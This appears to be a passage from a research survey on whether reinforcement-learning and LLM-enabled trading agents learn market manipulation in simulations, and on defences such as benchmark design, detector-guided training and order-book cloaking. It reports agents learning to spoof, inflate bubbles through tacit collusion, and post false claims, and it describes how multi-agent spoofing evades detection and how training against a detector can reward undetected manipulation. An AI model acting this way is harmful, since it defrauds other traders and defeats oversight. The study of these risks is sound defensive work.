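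A learning program found such a scheme in Mizuta (2020), *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, in a market of 900 programmed traders that partly followed trends. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random strategies, scores each one, and builds the next generation from the best performers with some random changes. He did not include manipulation in the score.

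The search took 15 million simulated markets, all using the same random numbers, so the background traders behaved identically until they reacted to the agent's trades. This removes the noise that made the benchmark agent's signal so faint. If a strategy earns 1 more than its predecessor, the change in strategy must be the cause, so one run of each is enough to compare them. A genetic algorithm also scores a whole strategy by its result, so it doesn't have to work out which early purchase led to which later profit.

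When the simulated market repeats exactly, the algorithm may fit its strategy to one particular history. For example, a trader can learn to buy just before a random rise at step 400, which is foresight, not manipulation. Mizuta's comparison with backtesting helps to separate the two. In backtesting, the agent trades against recorded prices that its orders cannot change. The algorithm can still learn when those prices will rise or fall, but it found no manipulation, so the result required other traders to respond to the agent's orders. Running the strategy with new random numbers would show whether it works more generally.

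The backtesting result matters in practice because firms often develop trading programs on historical data. A program trained only on recorded prices cannot learn that its own orders move prices, but it could begin to learn this if the firm kept training it after it started trading.

### Agents that plan a bubble together

With several speculators in the market, a price rise becomes harder to exploit. Suppose two speculators each own ten units, the price has reached 106, and each sale of ten units lowers it by 2. If they sell together, both receive an average of 104 per unit. If one sells first, it receives an average of 105 and the other receives 103. Each would like to sell just before the other, and if both expect this, neither has much reason to help push the price up.

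Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, call this problem time inconsistency, because a plan that suited everybody at the start stops suiting them once the bubble is large. The second obstacle they identify is that, if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who abandons the plan.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper by Goldstein for the European Central Bank, describes a simulated market with trend-followers, arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct the price, and a few informed speculators whose trades are large enough to affect the market. Two kinds of learning agents play the speculators. The first uses ordinary lookup-table Q-learning and only reacts to the rewards that past actions brought. The second also has a planning module, which lets it anticipate how a trade will change later conditions.

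The planning agents learned to manipulate the price together. When the asset's value rose, they bought heavily, pushed the price above the new value, and sold gradually to the trend-followers until the price came back down. The agents that only reacted did not do this. Nobody programmed the planning agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

The agents in the bubble experiment coordinate through a set of rules triggered by the price. Goldstein explains the basic idea with an earlier experiment on collusion, in which agents avoided trading aggressively because they had learned that it would push the price past a threshold and provoke the others to do the same. The rules in the bubble experiment are more complicated because the agents have to coordinate both the rise and the exit.

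Of the experiments here, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the learner. Both kinds of agent have the same opportunity to manipulate the market, but only those that plan take it. One plausible explanation is that pumping up a price costs money before it earns any, so an agent that mostly repeats what has just paid off will tend to give up too early. If so, it matters a great deal that the researchers supplied the planning module, because it gave the agents the ability the scheme required, even though the researchers didn't write the manipulation into it.

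The destabilising behaviour also depends on the market, and Dou and colleagues report it when trend-following is strong. In a related abstract for the Association of Financial Economists' *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), the same three researchers find that learning agents can either correct mispricing or ride a bubble for profit, depending on the market environment. In Goldstein's example, the manipulation starts from real news, and the agents exaggerate a price rise that was going to happen anyway. An investigator would find this harder to recognise than a rise with no news behind it. Goldstein expects these results to carry over to real markets, on the grounds that an agent has no information about whether it is in a simulation.

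### An agent that also writes posts

A classic pump-and-dump scheme relies more on talk than on trading. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning agent the means to attempt one. The agent trades about every 30 seconds in a simulation that replays recorded Nasdaq orders. Each time, it chooses how many shares to buy or sell and picks a number between −1 and 1 that sets the mood of a social media post, which a language model then writes.

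A second trader reads a sample of the posts about once a minute, classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the overall sentiment. It follows a fixed rule and never learns to discount the posts. Byrd set up an offline feed for the posts, partly to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

Byrd compared 180 trials in which the agent could not post with 180 in which it could. The agent's average profit was 50% higher when it could post (about $803, up from $533), and it was higher for seven of the nine securities he tested. He concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence the other trader. The agent's reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and its instructions did not mention deception.

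The overall gain of $270 could be due to chance. Results for a single security often varied by $2,000 or more between trials. If the trials are independent, the gain is only about 1.4 standard errors, and at least seven improvements out of nine would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Both experiments used the same stocks and days, so a day-by-day comparison might give a clearer answer, but Byrd reports no significance test.

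It is also unclear whose money the agent won. The trader who reads the posts lost only about $2.50 more per trial on average when the agent could post, so nearly all of the extra $270 would have to come from the recorded orders. That could happen if the misled trader moved the price and the agent then traded with the recorded orders at better prices. Recorded orders can't react to such a move, though the people who placed them probably would have.

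Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour of data it had trained on. In earlier trials without the second trader, the agent made over $500 on average in an hour it had already seen and about $20 in half an hour it had not. Most of its skill was therefore knowledge of that particular hour. An agent that knows a rise is coming can better judge when to post an optimistic signal.

Posts change the second trader's behaviour even if the agent picks their mood at random. As another control, Byrd could run the trained agent with random moods, without changing how it trades, and see how much of the $270 remains. Only the part that disappears would be due to learned manipulation.

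The agent chose only a mood, and the language model turned it into false claims about the company and its shares. One post accused an unnamed trader of attempting a pump-and-dump and complained that somebody had sold 10,000 shares within minutes, though no such sale had happened. If a firm deployed such a system, neither program would contain the whole scheme, because the motive would come from the trading program and the false claims from the language model.

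### How much data and help discovery took

The five experiments left very different amounts of work to the agent.

| Study | Why the price path could be profitable | What the researchers supplied | What the agent had to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Large trades move the price proportionally less | A reward that favours buying, and a forced final sale | How much to buy at each step |
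| Mizuta | Others follow trends | A market that repeats exactly | When to buy and sell |
| Dou and colleagues | Others follow trends | Information about the asset's value, and a planning module | How to coordinate the rise and the exit |
| Byrd | Another trader believes the posts | A control for the mood of each post | Which mood suits its trades |
| Aldridge and colleagues | The agent's trades cannot move it | A bonus for changing position | Nothing about manipulation |

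The amount of training varied even more. Byrd's agent made about 600 decisions in five passes through a single hour. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent made 10,000 free choices, 20 in each of 500 runs. Mizuta's algorithm went through 15 million complete market simulations.

These totals don't rank the problems by difficulty. Mizuta's figure is the length of the search, not the point at which manipulation first appeared, and a genetic algorithm discards most of what it tries. Byrd's agent needed little data partly because it only had to do well in an hour it had already seen. The market with the tenth root is easy because every purchase below 0.137 units a step is profitable in the 20-and-1 plan, so an agent can start with tiny trades and increase them without a period of losses. A trader who relies on trend-followers may have to push the price some distance, at a loss, before anybody follows.

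None of the experiments gives a reliable success rate. Mizuta ran his experiment once, and Tsaknaki and colleagues show training curves for four runs. Even if all four agents had learned a profitable strategy, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 47%. Their 1,000 test runs measure how well a finished policy performs, not how often training produces a profitable one. Training 100 agents from different random starting points would narrow the range considerably, and in a market as simple as theirs it would take only 50,000 runs.

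## What keeps an agent from learning the strategy?

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent manipulation, but the only ones they appear to have tested on a trial-and-error learner target spoofing. The main proposals against benchmark manipulation, changing the agent's reward or changing the benchmark, rest on theory.

### Leaving the outside position out of the reward

The agent's reward in the Michigan benchmark experiment included the payoff of its outside position. Without that payoff in the reward, the agent would have no direct incentive to move the benchmark. The earlier formula for a small distortion, ψ*sd* − *cd*², would reduce to the cost term, −*cd*², so the best distortion would be zero.

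This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it covers only one motive for manipulation. Byrd's agent learned to spoof even though it had no position outside its market.

A firm could also reintroduce the incentive when it chooses among trained agents. Suppose a firm with 40 benchmark-linked units trains 20 agents on market surplus alone, then keeps the one that produces the highest total profit for the firm. Randomness in training makes the agents differ slightly, so their price offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 300. The largest of the 20 offsets will be about 560 on average. With the invented values used earlier for the Michigan market, the agent with that offset loses about 125 by distorting its prices but earns the firm 1,120 on the benchmark, so it looks like the best trader.

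In practice, luck would also affect which agent the firm keeps. If the benchmark payment varies by 8,000 from day to day and the firm compares 250 days for each agent, the agent it keeps will have an average offset of about 430. The firm can choose this agent without having rewarded it for moving the benchmark or knowing why it did well.

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of selection. Further training on market surplus would pull the offset back to zero. The selection would also benefit the firm only while its position keeps the same sign, because a constant upward bias helps a firm that gains from a high benchmark but hurts it once its position reverses.

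A firm may have a good reason, such as hedging, to tell its agent about the outside position. It could still base the agent's reward on a benchmark that excludes the agent's own trades. In the first worked example, the VWAP recalculated this way stays at 100 after the ten purchases at 105, so the agent loses 50. The agent could still gain by getting others to trade at higher prices, as a spoofer does.

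### Why benchmarks weight trades by size

A benchmark's administrator cannot change traders' rewards, but it can choose how to calculate the benchmark from their trades. *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by the economists Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak, describes a model of that choice. The administrator sees the price and size of each trade but not the trader's name. Each price is a noisy signal of the asset's true value, and some traders have distorted their prices. The administrator calculates a weighted average of the prices, choosing the weights that make it most accurate given how traders will respond to them.

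A benchmark should give small trades almost no weight, because making them at distorted prices costs little. In the worked example, others made 100 trades of one unit each at 100. If the manipulator now makes ten purchases of 0.1 units each at 105, it loses 5 instead of 50. A plain average of the 110 prices still rises to 100.45, so a position of 11 units recovers the loss. The VWAP rises only to about 100.05, so it would take 101 units to recover the loss.

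In Duffie and Dworczak's solution, a trade's weight in the benchmark rises with its size and then levels off, since a very large trade may come from somebody with an unusually strong incentive to manipulate. They also find that an administrator usually can't eliminate manipulation, and shouldn't even where it can, because a benchmark that removes every incentive to manipulate has to make poor use of the honest trades. A benchmark fixed at 100, for example, would be impossible to manipulate but would ignore those trades entirely.

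If weights level off as trades get larger, a manipulator can gain weight by splitting its order. For example, if a trade of 100 units counts no more than a trade of 20, splitting the 100 units into five equal trades gives five times the weight. Only weights proportional to size, as in a VWAP, give the same total however the trader divides the order. The working-paper version of *Robust benchmark design* shows that VWAP is the best unbiased weighted average if the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting. The published version (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) also identifies the only weighted average that is robust to a certain form of collusion among traders.

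These results are mathematical. The Michigan simulation could not have tested the advantage of weighting by size because every order in it was for one unit.

### Would a median be safer?

The best benchmark depends on how the cost of manipulation varies with the size of the distortion. In *From Means to Medians* (2025), the manipulator chooses how far to distort each price, whereas in Duffie and Dworczak's model it chooses how much to trade. If the cost rises at an increasing rate as the distortion grows, the best benchmark is a weighted mean that gives less weight to prices that are cheaper to distort at the margin. If distorting a price at all has a fixed cost instead, the best benchmark is a weighted median.

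Using a median as the benchmark would not necessarily stop a learning agent from starting to manipulate. Suppose there are 25 trades at different prices, and the agent's trade is as likely as any other to be the middle one. A small increase in its price then has a 1 in 25 chance of raising the median by the same amount, and otherwise has no effect. On average, the increase would move a mean of the 25 prices just as much. The agent would probably learn more slowly with a median, because most of its attempts would leave the benchmark unchanged.

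The median limits large distortions. If prices typically vary by about 1,000, moving one trade from below the median to above it raises the median by roughly 100, and increasing that price further has no effect. By contrast, raising one price by 5,000 would raise the mean by 200.

### A benchmark that honest traders can match

Making a benchmark hard to move can make it harder to use. A fund that has promised its clients the benchmark price wants to trade at that price. *Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective* (Mitra, 2019) models this with a benchmark calculated over two periods. If the benchmark gives each period a fixed weight of one half, the fund can buy half its units in each and pay exactly the benchmark price.

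A VWAP's weights depend on volumes that nobody knows until trading ends. Suppose the fund buys half in each period, at 100 and then 102, and pays 101 on average. If 80% of the trading took place in the first period, the VWAP is 100.4 and the fund has overpaid by 0.6.

Fixed weights are easier to exploit, though. In Mitra's model, a manipulator who buys *v* units raises the price by *cv*/*u*, where *u* is the volume that others trade in that period and *c* is a constant. With 80 units of outside trading in the first period and 20 in the second, the effect of each purchase on the benchmark is:

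| Benchmark | Buying in the busy period | Buying in the quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.00625*c* | 0.025*c* |
| VWAP | 0.01*c* | 0.01*c* |

Fixed weights let the manipulator concentrate on the quiet period, while VWAP makes the two periods equally attractive to manipulate. If everyone could predict the volumes, fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would serve both purposes, so the two purposes conflict because volume is uncertain. Mitra therefore looks for the best mix of fixed and volume-based weights, which closely resembles VWAP.

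Baldauf, Frei and Mollner (2020), in *Principal Trading Arrangements*, reach a similar conclusion for a dealer who buys on a client's behalf and charges the client a benchmark price. Suppose the dealer buys 100 units, 90 at a price of 100 and the last ten at 105, for a total of 10,050. If the contract uses the closing price of 105, the client pays 10,500 and the dealer makes 450. If it uses the VWAP and others have traded 100 units at 100, the client pays 10,025 and the dealer loses 25. Baldauf and colleagues prove that a VWAP contract is the best possible if price impact is temporary and the dealer can forecast volumes perfectly, and nearly the best if these conditions hold approximately.

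The break-even rule from the first worked example gives the same answer. This dealer's benchmark-linked position equals its own purchases, which can't exceed the total volume in the window. The dealer in the earlier currency example avoided this limit by buying 190 of its 200 units before the window opened. A trader with a large derivatives position doesn't face the limit.

### Longer windows and more volume

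Duffie and Dworczak also suggest calculating benchmarks from more trades, by lengthening the window or including more kinds of transaction. The window for the currency fixing went from one minute to five in 2015, according to Mitra.

If a window five times as long brings five times as much trading, the outside volume in the first worked example rises from 100 to 500 units, and the break-even position rises from 110 to 510. A trader with 200 benchmark-linked units who made 41 by manipulating the short window would lose about 30 by manipulating the long one.

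With a longer window, an agent that would be trading anyway should learn a smaller distortion, but it still has an incentive to distort the benchmark. In the invented version of the Michigan market, suppose the longer window has five times the volume and the agent keeps its share. Each point of offset then moves the benchmark as far as before but costs five times as much, because the agent applies it to five times as many trades. The best offset and the gain from it both fall from 2,500 to 500.

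A wider currency window also makes honest business riskier. A study by Roel Oomen and Johannes Muhle-Karbe, described in The Full FX's *FX Fixes*, found that it lowers clients' costs but increases dealers' risk and their expected losses on smaller transactions. In *Quants dive into FX fixing windows debate*, Muhle-Karbe adds that data from the present window can't reliably show what would happen in a 20-minute one, because dealers would change their strategies. A simulation would avoid that problem if its agents retrained after each change of window.

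### How Byrd's agent learned to spoof

Byrd's experiment is the most direct test of prevention, because he trained similar agents with and without a safeguard. He used ABIDES, an open-source simulator, and filled the market with three kinds of programmed trader:

- 500 zero-intelligence traders
- 500 value traders, who buy when the price is below their own valuation and sell when it is above
- ten fast traders who predict short-term price changes from the order book

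The agent uses a lookup table. Seven yes-or-no facts describe its situation, including whether it owns shares, has orders waiting, or would meet its profit target by selling now. It has six actions: buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel all waiting orders, replace them at a new price, or do nothing. The table needs at most 768 entries, compared with about 37 million in the earlier estimate for the benchmark market. The reward is the dollar gain or loss whenever the agent sells its shares, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

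Byrd first gave the agent only three of the actions: buy immediately, sell and do nothing. It could not leave orders waiting or cancel them, so it could not spoof. After ten simulated days of training, it earned an average of $405 a day. Restricting an agent's orders can therefore prevent spoofing, but many honest strategies, including market making, need waiting orders. The restriction would not stop a benchmark manipulator, who only has to buy.

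With all six actions, the agent learned to buy shares, place a large buy order below the best price, wait for the fast traders to bid the price up, sell its shares and cancel the order. Its reward had no term for spoofing. However, Byrd fixed the large order's size, between 750 and 2,500 shares, and its distance from the best price, so the agent had to discover only when to use the false order.

### Using a detector as a guide

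To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it. He ran the market with a hand-written spoofer and collected about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of them from the spoofer. The network learned to score each sequence from 0 (normal) to 1 (spoofing). In testing, it missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms.

The detector's only inputs are whether each action is an order or a cancellation and whether it is on the buying or selling side. That was enough to recognise one programmed spoofer in this market, but it may not be enough in a real one. Traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, according to figures cited in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018).

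Byrd tried two ways of using the score, Θ. The first, reward shaping, multiplies the agent's profit on a sale by 1 − Θ, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as $10. This penalty can reduce a profit to zero but cannot turn it into a loss. If spoofing earns 100 times as much as honest trading, the agent will still prefer it unless the score is above 0.99.

The second method, action reranking, changes how the agent chooses an action but leaves the reward unchanged. The program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, uses the detector to give the result a score Θ, and multiplies the action's learned value by 1 − Θ. If a spoofing action has a value of 2 and an honest one has a value of 1, the agent spoofs 73% of the time under Byrd's rule for choosing at random between them. A score of 0.9 for the spoofing action and zero for the honest one lowers this to 31%. As a side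 effect, the formula makes an action with a negative value more attractive when the detector flags it, because multiplying −1 by 0.1 gives −0.1.

### Did the guided agents stop spoofing?

Detector scores fell sharply under both methods. The last column of the table multiplies Byrd's average loss per trader by the number of fast order-book traders.

| Agent | Average detector score | Agent's daily profit | Combined daily loss of the ten order-book traders |
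|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions only | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
| All actions, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7.02 million |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

The unguided agent kept less than 1% of what the order-book traders lost. Almost all the rest went to the zero-intelligence and value traders, who weren't spoofing. A spoofer's profit can therefore greatly understate the harm it does. Guidance reduced the order-book traders' losses by almost 90% and left the agent with about a third of its profit. It also eliminated the unguided agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted its false orders.

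Byrd concludes that the guided agents made a good profit without learning to spoof. He acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high detector score, and the rest of the table gives some reason to doubt his conclusion. The guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the agent with three actions, and the order-book traders, whom false orders mislead, lost about 55 times as much. The guided agents may have spoofed occasionally, or misled these traders in a way that didn't resemble the programmed spoofer's.

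The guided agents may also have found honest uses for waiting orders. Byrd could check this by training the same agent with waiting orders too small to influence other traders. If its profit fell to a few hundred dollars, most of the guided agents' profit probably came from misleading them.

Byrd warns that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together. Training against a detector can make the problem worse, because an agent that finds a profitable form of manipulation with a low detector score is rewarded for using it.

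### The Bowdoin follow-up

*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project that Byrd supervised at Bowdoin College, replaced the lookup table with a neural network. The new agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel orders, but it often learned to profit without spoofing. Warlick suggests that it was better at inferring hidden features of the market, such as the market maker's habits. If so, a more capable learner may sometimes be less likely to spoof because it has better ways to profit honestly.

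Warlick also let several agents share information before their orders reached the exchange. They could remain profitable while making spoofing much harder to detect, because one agent could place the false order while another made the sale. An investigator who doesn't know which accounts work together has to test combinations of them, and 100 accounts yield about 79 million groups of up to five. But a firm that trains its own agents knows which ones work together and can check their combined orders. The project did not establish whether guidance of that kind would stop a group from spoofing.

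### Could a detector recognise a motive in another market?

Byrd's detector could not recognise the benchmark manipulation in the Michigan experiment. It receives no prices, so it cannot distinguish a purchase at 105 from one at 100. Adding prices would help it detect large overpayments, but an honest buyer in a hurry might also pay 105. If the manipulator and the honest buyer make the same purchases, any detector that receives only that market's orders must give them the same score. Besides hedging, trades made to rebalance index funds or to meet a broker's duty to get good terms for clients can look like manipulation, as Cornerstone Research notes.

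Another Bowdoin project gives an example of a motive that order records leave out. Dasgupta found that a learning broker placed its own order before a client's order in the same direction. Dasgupta acknowledges that this may have been a coincidence, but it is suspicious because the broker had access to the client's order beforehand, which the exchange's records would not show.

A firm knows its own positions in other markets, so it could give its detector the missing information. It could produce training examples by running a programmed benchmark manipulator, like that of Shearer and colleagues, with ψ set to 40, −40 and zero. The detector could then learn that high bids are more suspicious from a trader who gains when the benchmark rises. Small distortions would still be hard to notice among traders whose private values vary so widely. No published experiment appears to have tested such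 a detector, either for monitoring agents or for guiding their training.

### Hiding part of the order book

An exchange can also make spoofing less effective by hiding part of the order book from traders. The cloaking mechanism that Wang and colleagues propose hides the *K* best prices on each side, but orders at those prices can still trade. If *K* is 1 and there are bids at 100, 99 and 98, traders see only the bids at 99 and 98.

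The programmed spoofer keeps its large buy order one price step below the best visible bid, so cloaking moves that order from 99 to 98. Belief-learning traders can infer nothing about a bid of 99 from an unsuccessful bid at 98, so the false order has less influence on the prices that matter.

Wang and colleagues tested cloaking with 64 programmed background traders and a programmed trader that could choose whether to spoof. In the three environments that the Michigan group later used for its benchmark study, it considerably reduced the price distortion and the profit from spoofing. In most settings, cloaking also made the trader less likely to spoof, and in some the trader stopped entirely.

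Cloaking the order book hides information from honest traders as well as manipulators. Hiding one or two price levels still left the background traders better off in the markets with low and medium shocks. With high shocks, even a little cloaking did more harm than good, because hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. Cloaking would also do little to stop a trader who moves a benchmark by overpaying, since its purchases count toward the VWAP whether or not anyone can see the order book.

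Other researchers have changed how the market matches orders. *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets* (Liu, Polukarov and colleagues, 2022) simulates exchanges that collect orders and match them in batches. Spoofing could still be profitable, but it had less effect than in continuous trading. Wang and Wellman, with two co-authors, extended their earlier work in 2021 by changing the background traders instead. One type of trader ignores orders at prices where a spoofer is likely to place them, and another corrects its own bids for the bias that false orders cause.

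None of these experiments tested whether a learning agent could get around the new rules. Wang and colleagues programmed a spoofer that probes for hidden bids by placing one-unit orders at slightly higher prices, then moves its large order closer to the market. With enough attempts, this spoofer earned more than the trader had earned under cloaking without probing. They still judge probing not worthwhile, because it takes repeated attempts, risks unwanted trades and could attract an investigator's attention. An agent rewarded only for its trading profit would take account of the unwanted trades, but it would have no reason to limit its attempts or avoid an investigator's attention.

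## How closely do the simulated markets resemble real ones?

Simulated markets leave out much of what happens in real ones. Opponents who never adapt and unlimited free practice tend to make manipulation easier than it would be in a real market, while trading a single security one unit at a time can make it harder. The Michigan benchmark market has all of these features.

### A small market with one-unit orders

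The simulated market is tiny, with ten background traders and one manipulator, but the number of traders matters less than the size of the benchmark-linked position relative to trading volume. In the invented version of the Michigan market used earlier, each point of offset raises the benchmark by 0.05, and a manipulator with a position of 40 units gains 2,500 at the best offset, which is also 2,500. If the others trade ten times as much and the manipulator trades as often as before, each point raises the benchmark by only about 0.005, so the best offset falls to 250 and the gain to 25. If the position also grows tenfold, to 400 units, the best offset and the gain both return to 2,500.

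The small market therefore makes manipulation too easy only if a 40-unit position is unrealistically large for it. The position may be realistic, since Zhang observes that the contracts settled on a benchmark often far exceed the trades that determine it.

The limits that Shearer and colleagues put on orders and holdings work against the manipulator. In the first worked example, a manipulator with a ψ of 400 did best by buying 100 units. In the simulation, it could buy that many only by repeatedly selling some of them again. The programmed manipulator can't choose to buy, because the simulation decides at random whether each of its orders is a purchase or a sale. A real trader who wanted a higher benchmark could buy every time, in any quantity.

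With only one security, a simulated manipulator can't use a related market, but it also doesn't face traders who bring in cheaper units from elsewhere. *Microstructure and Macrobehavior in the Modern U.S. Equity Market* (Ratliff-Crain, 2026) counts 18 exchanges for US shares. If a manipulator pushes a share up to 103 on one of them while it still costs 101 on another, arbitrageurs will buy at 101 and sell to the manipulator at 103. The manipulator then has to buy many more shares to keep the price up.

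### Opponents who do not fight back

The background traders in the benchmark market can change how readily they accept waiting offers, but they can't learn that one particular trader overpays. If they could, manipulation would not necessarily become less profitable. In an earlier example, the manipulator paid 101,300 for a unit that was worth 100,000 to it, in a run with 25 other trades, and ended up 700 ahead. If the seller had learned that this buyer would pay 101,500 and had asked for that much, the manipulator would have lost 1,500 on the purchase but gained about 2,308 on its 40 benchmark-linked units, leaving it 808 ahead. The higher price increases its profit because it holds more benchmark-linked units (40) than there are trades in the run (26).

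The simulation leaves out the trader who holds the other side of the benchmark contract. That trader would have a ψ of −40 and just as much reason to push prices down as the manipulator has to push them up. If both could trade, their effects on the benchmark might largely cancel, and both would still lose money by trading at bad prices. Leaving out the second trader probably makes manipulation look more profitable than it would be in a real market.

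In the other experiments, manipulators benefit more from facing opponents who never learn to resist manipulation. Wang and Wellman's belief-learning traders treat a false order like any other, no matter how often such orders have misled them. The trend-followers in the bubble experiments keep buying as the speculators inflate prices. Real traders who lost money this way would eventually change their strategy or run out of money.

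Zero-intelligence traders in the Michigan market observe the fundamental directly, though imprecisely, so they don't take someone else's heavy buying as good news and raise their own bids, as real traders might. The lack of this reaction makes manipulation harder.

### Fees, fines and free practice

Trading fees would hurt some schemes much more than others. A trader who was going to buy anyway pays the same fee at 95 as at 95.1, so fees do little to discourage a small distortion of an honest trade. They matter more for round trips whose only purpose is to move the price. In the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues built, buying 1.4 units in 20 small trades and selling them all at once earns about 0.0005. The purchases and sale total 2.8 units at a price near 1, so a fee of 0.02% would turn the profit into a loss.

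Surveillance adds the risk of a fine, so a simulation that omits it overstates what a firm would earn from manipulation. But if the agent trained without fines, the simulation may still represent its behavior accurately.

Being able to practice for free in a simulator is a large advantage. At one run per trading day, the roughly 26,000 runs needed to detect the gain from an offset of 100 in the Michigan market would take about 104 years. An offset of 2,500 would need only about 160 days, but mistakes would lose the trader real money, and the market might change in the meantime. A firm would therefore probably train its agent in a simulator first, and what the agent learned would depend on how closely the simulator matched the real market.

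### Would the same agent behave the same way in a real market?

Goldstein argues that this is a minor concern. Researchers worry that human subjects act differently in a laboratory than in their normal lives, but Goldstein thinks the problem is unlikely to arise with AI agents, since "they do not know the difference". He also points out that the alternatives to simulation are weak, because economists have no established theory of how large learning algorithms interact, and market data don't reveal which traders use which algorithms.

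He is right that a trained policy doesn't become cautious because real money is at stake. If it learned to pay 105 after certain observations, it will pay 105 whenever it receives them again. But its profit also depends on how other traders respond. The manipulator in the first worked example made 41 with 200 benchmark-linked units, but it would have lost about 18 if its high bids had attracted another 200 trades at 100. An agent that kept learning in such a market would tend to stop paying 105.

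In Goldstein's experiments, agents colluded when the market had either little random noise or a lot, but not in between. The threat of retaliation described earlier kept them from trading aggressively when there was little noise, while in very noisy markets they had stopped trading aggressively altogether after a few bad results. To predict from these results whether real agents will collude, we would need to know how noisy the real market is. Goldstein also says that studying an algorithm in isolation is not enough, because the other algorithms are part of its environment.

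Noise can also hide an agent's profit without changing the agent's behavior, as probably happened with Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent at the highest volatility. Goldstein's argument is convincing as a claim about the software, but it is no reason to expect the same profits or effect on prices in real markets.

### Matching the statistics of real prices

Researchers usually judge a simulated market by checking whether its prices have the same statistical properties as real ones. Economists call these properties stylised facts, and they appear in many markets and periods. For example, extreme price changes are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, and large changes tend to come in clusters.

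The list of stylised facts needs checking too. Ratliff-Crain tested 11 facts from a well-known 2001 study against 101 days of trades, from 2018 and 2019, in the 30 Dow Jones shares. Within the trading day, he found support for eight and none for the other three. Those three include the leverage effect, or the tendency of prices to become more volatile after a fall. A simulation tuned to show all 11 would resemble these shares less closely than one tuned to show only the eight, at least over short periods.

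In real markets, past price changes are still of almost no use for predicting the next ones, and the Michigan market reproduces this poorly. Its fundamental returns to the mean so quickly that, by the published formula, changes over successive periods of 100 steps have a correlation of about −0.5, so a rise is usually followed by a fall. Because the background traders can predict the final value so well for most of the run, the manipulator can't change their estimates of it by buying. Their prices are therefore harder to move than they would be in a market where nobody knows the true value.

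Even a good match with real price patterns is limited evidence, and it can't establish that simulated traders would react realistically to a manipulator. *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations* (Wheeler and Varner, 2023) reproduced several stylised facts, though not all those it tested, without fitting its model to historical data. It did so with many traders who choose at random how to divide their money among the available assets. Its simulator handles several assets at once, which would be useful for an experiment on linked markets, but researchers would still have to add arbitrageurs to connect the prices.

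### Matching the response to a trade

For manipulation, the most important property is how far a trade moves the price and how long the effect lasts. Cho (2026), in *Adaptive Market Making using Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulation*, shows that a simulation can match most of the stylised facts and still get this wrong. He tuned a market of 1,000 programmed traders to resemble Bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance, then compared its price impact with that of real Bitcoin futures. He used the formula

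impact = *k*σ(*Q* / *V*)^δ

where *Q* is the net amount bought in five seconds, *V* and σ are the recent average volume and volatility, and *k* is a constant. The exponent δ (delta) determines how impact grows with the size of the trade. If δ is 1, a trade twice as large moves the price twice as far. Cho estimated a δ of 0.58 for the real futures, so doubling a trade raises its impact by only about half. In his tuned simulation, impact grew in direct proportion to size. A market made up only of zero-intelligence traders gave the same result.

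A simulator that makes price impact proportional to trade size understates the impact of small trades. If it gives the right impact for a trade of 100 units, it will give a trade of 10 units 10% of that impact, when the real figure would be about 26%. An agent that tried to move the price with many small purchases would find this harder in the simulator than in a real market.

Real price impact also fades. Cho attributes this to orders that traders keep to themselves. Someone willing to sell at 100 may not reveal it while the best offer is 98, because a large visible order would give potential buyers a reason to wait. If a big purchase uses up the offers below 101, that seller offers at 100 and the price comes back down. A manipulator who pushes up the price will meet sellers whose orders weren't visible beforehand.

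To get a more realistic price response, Cho built a second model, PRIME, in which 1,000 traders place limit orders around the current price and 30 others trade immediately whenever the price differs from their estimate of the asset's true value. These 30 take more units when more are on offer. He also added ten traders who follow trends and ten who bet against them. Price impact in this market grows less than proportionally with trade size and partly fades afterwards, as in real markets. But it doesn't fade along the same curve, and Cho leaves matching the actual size of the impact to future work.

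In Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, permanent impact grows with the tenth root of trade size, an exponent of 0.1. Replacing that exponent with Cho's 0.58 in the formula for their two-speed plans, while keeping the impact of a one-unit trade the same, cuts a round trip's best expected profit from about 0.00104 to about 0.000016. The comparison is rough, because Cho's figure includes temporary impact and comes from a different market. Still, the profit depends heavily on an assumption that researchers can check against data. Permanent impact in their market also never fades, which makes manipulation even easier.

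### Replaying recorded orders

Another way to make a simulation realistic is to fill it with real orders. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) introduced minABIDES, a simulator that replays every Nasdaq order for a chosen share and day. Learning agents and programmed traders can trade against the recorded orders and against one another. Without these added traders, the simulator reproduces the historical order book exactly. Byrd notes that ABIDES, the simulator he used for his spoofing experiment, and the Michigan group's MarketSim instead drive prices with random processes that return to a mean.

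Byrd added four kinds of simple trader to the recorded orders. One kind traded at random. The other three followed trends, read the order book, or traded towards an estimate of true value, and they usually do well in mean-reverting simulations. All four lost money on average when trading against the recorded orders. Byrd's explanation is that these orders include the strategies of investment banks and hedge funds. A strategy that makes money in a mean-reverting simulation, whether manipulative or honest, may therefore fail in a real market.

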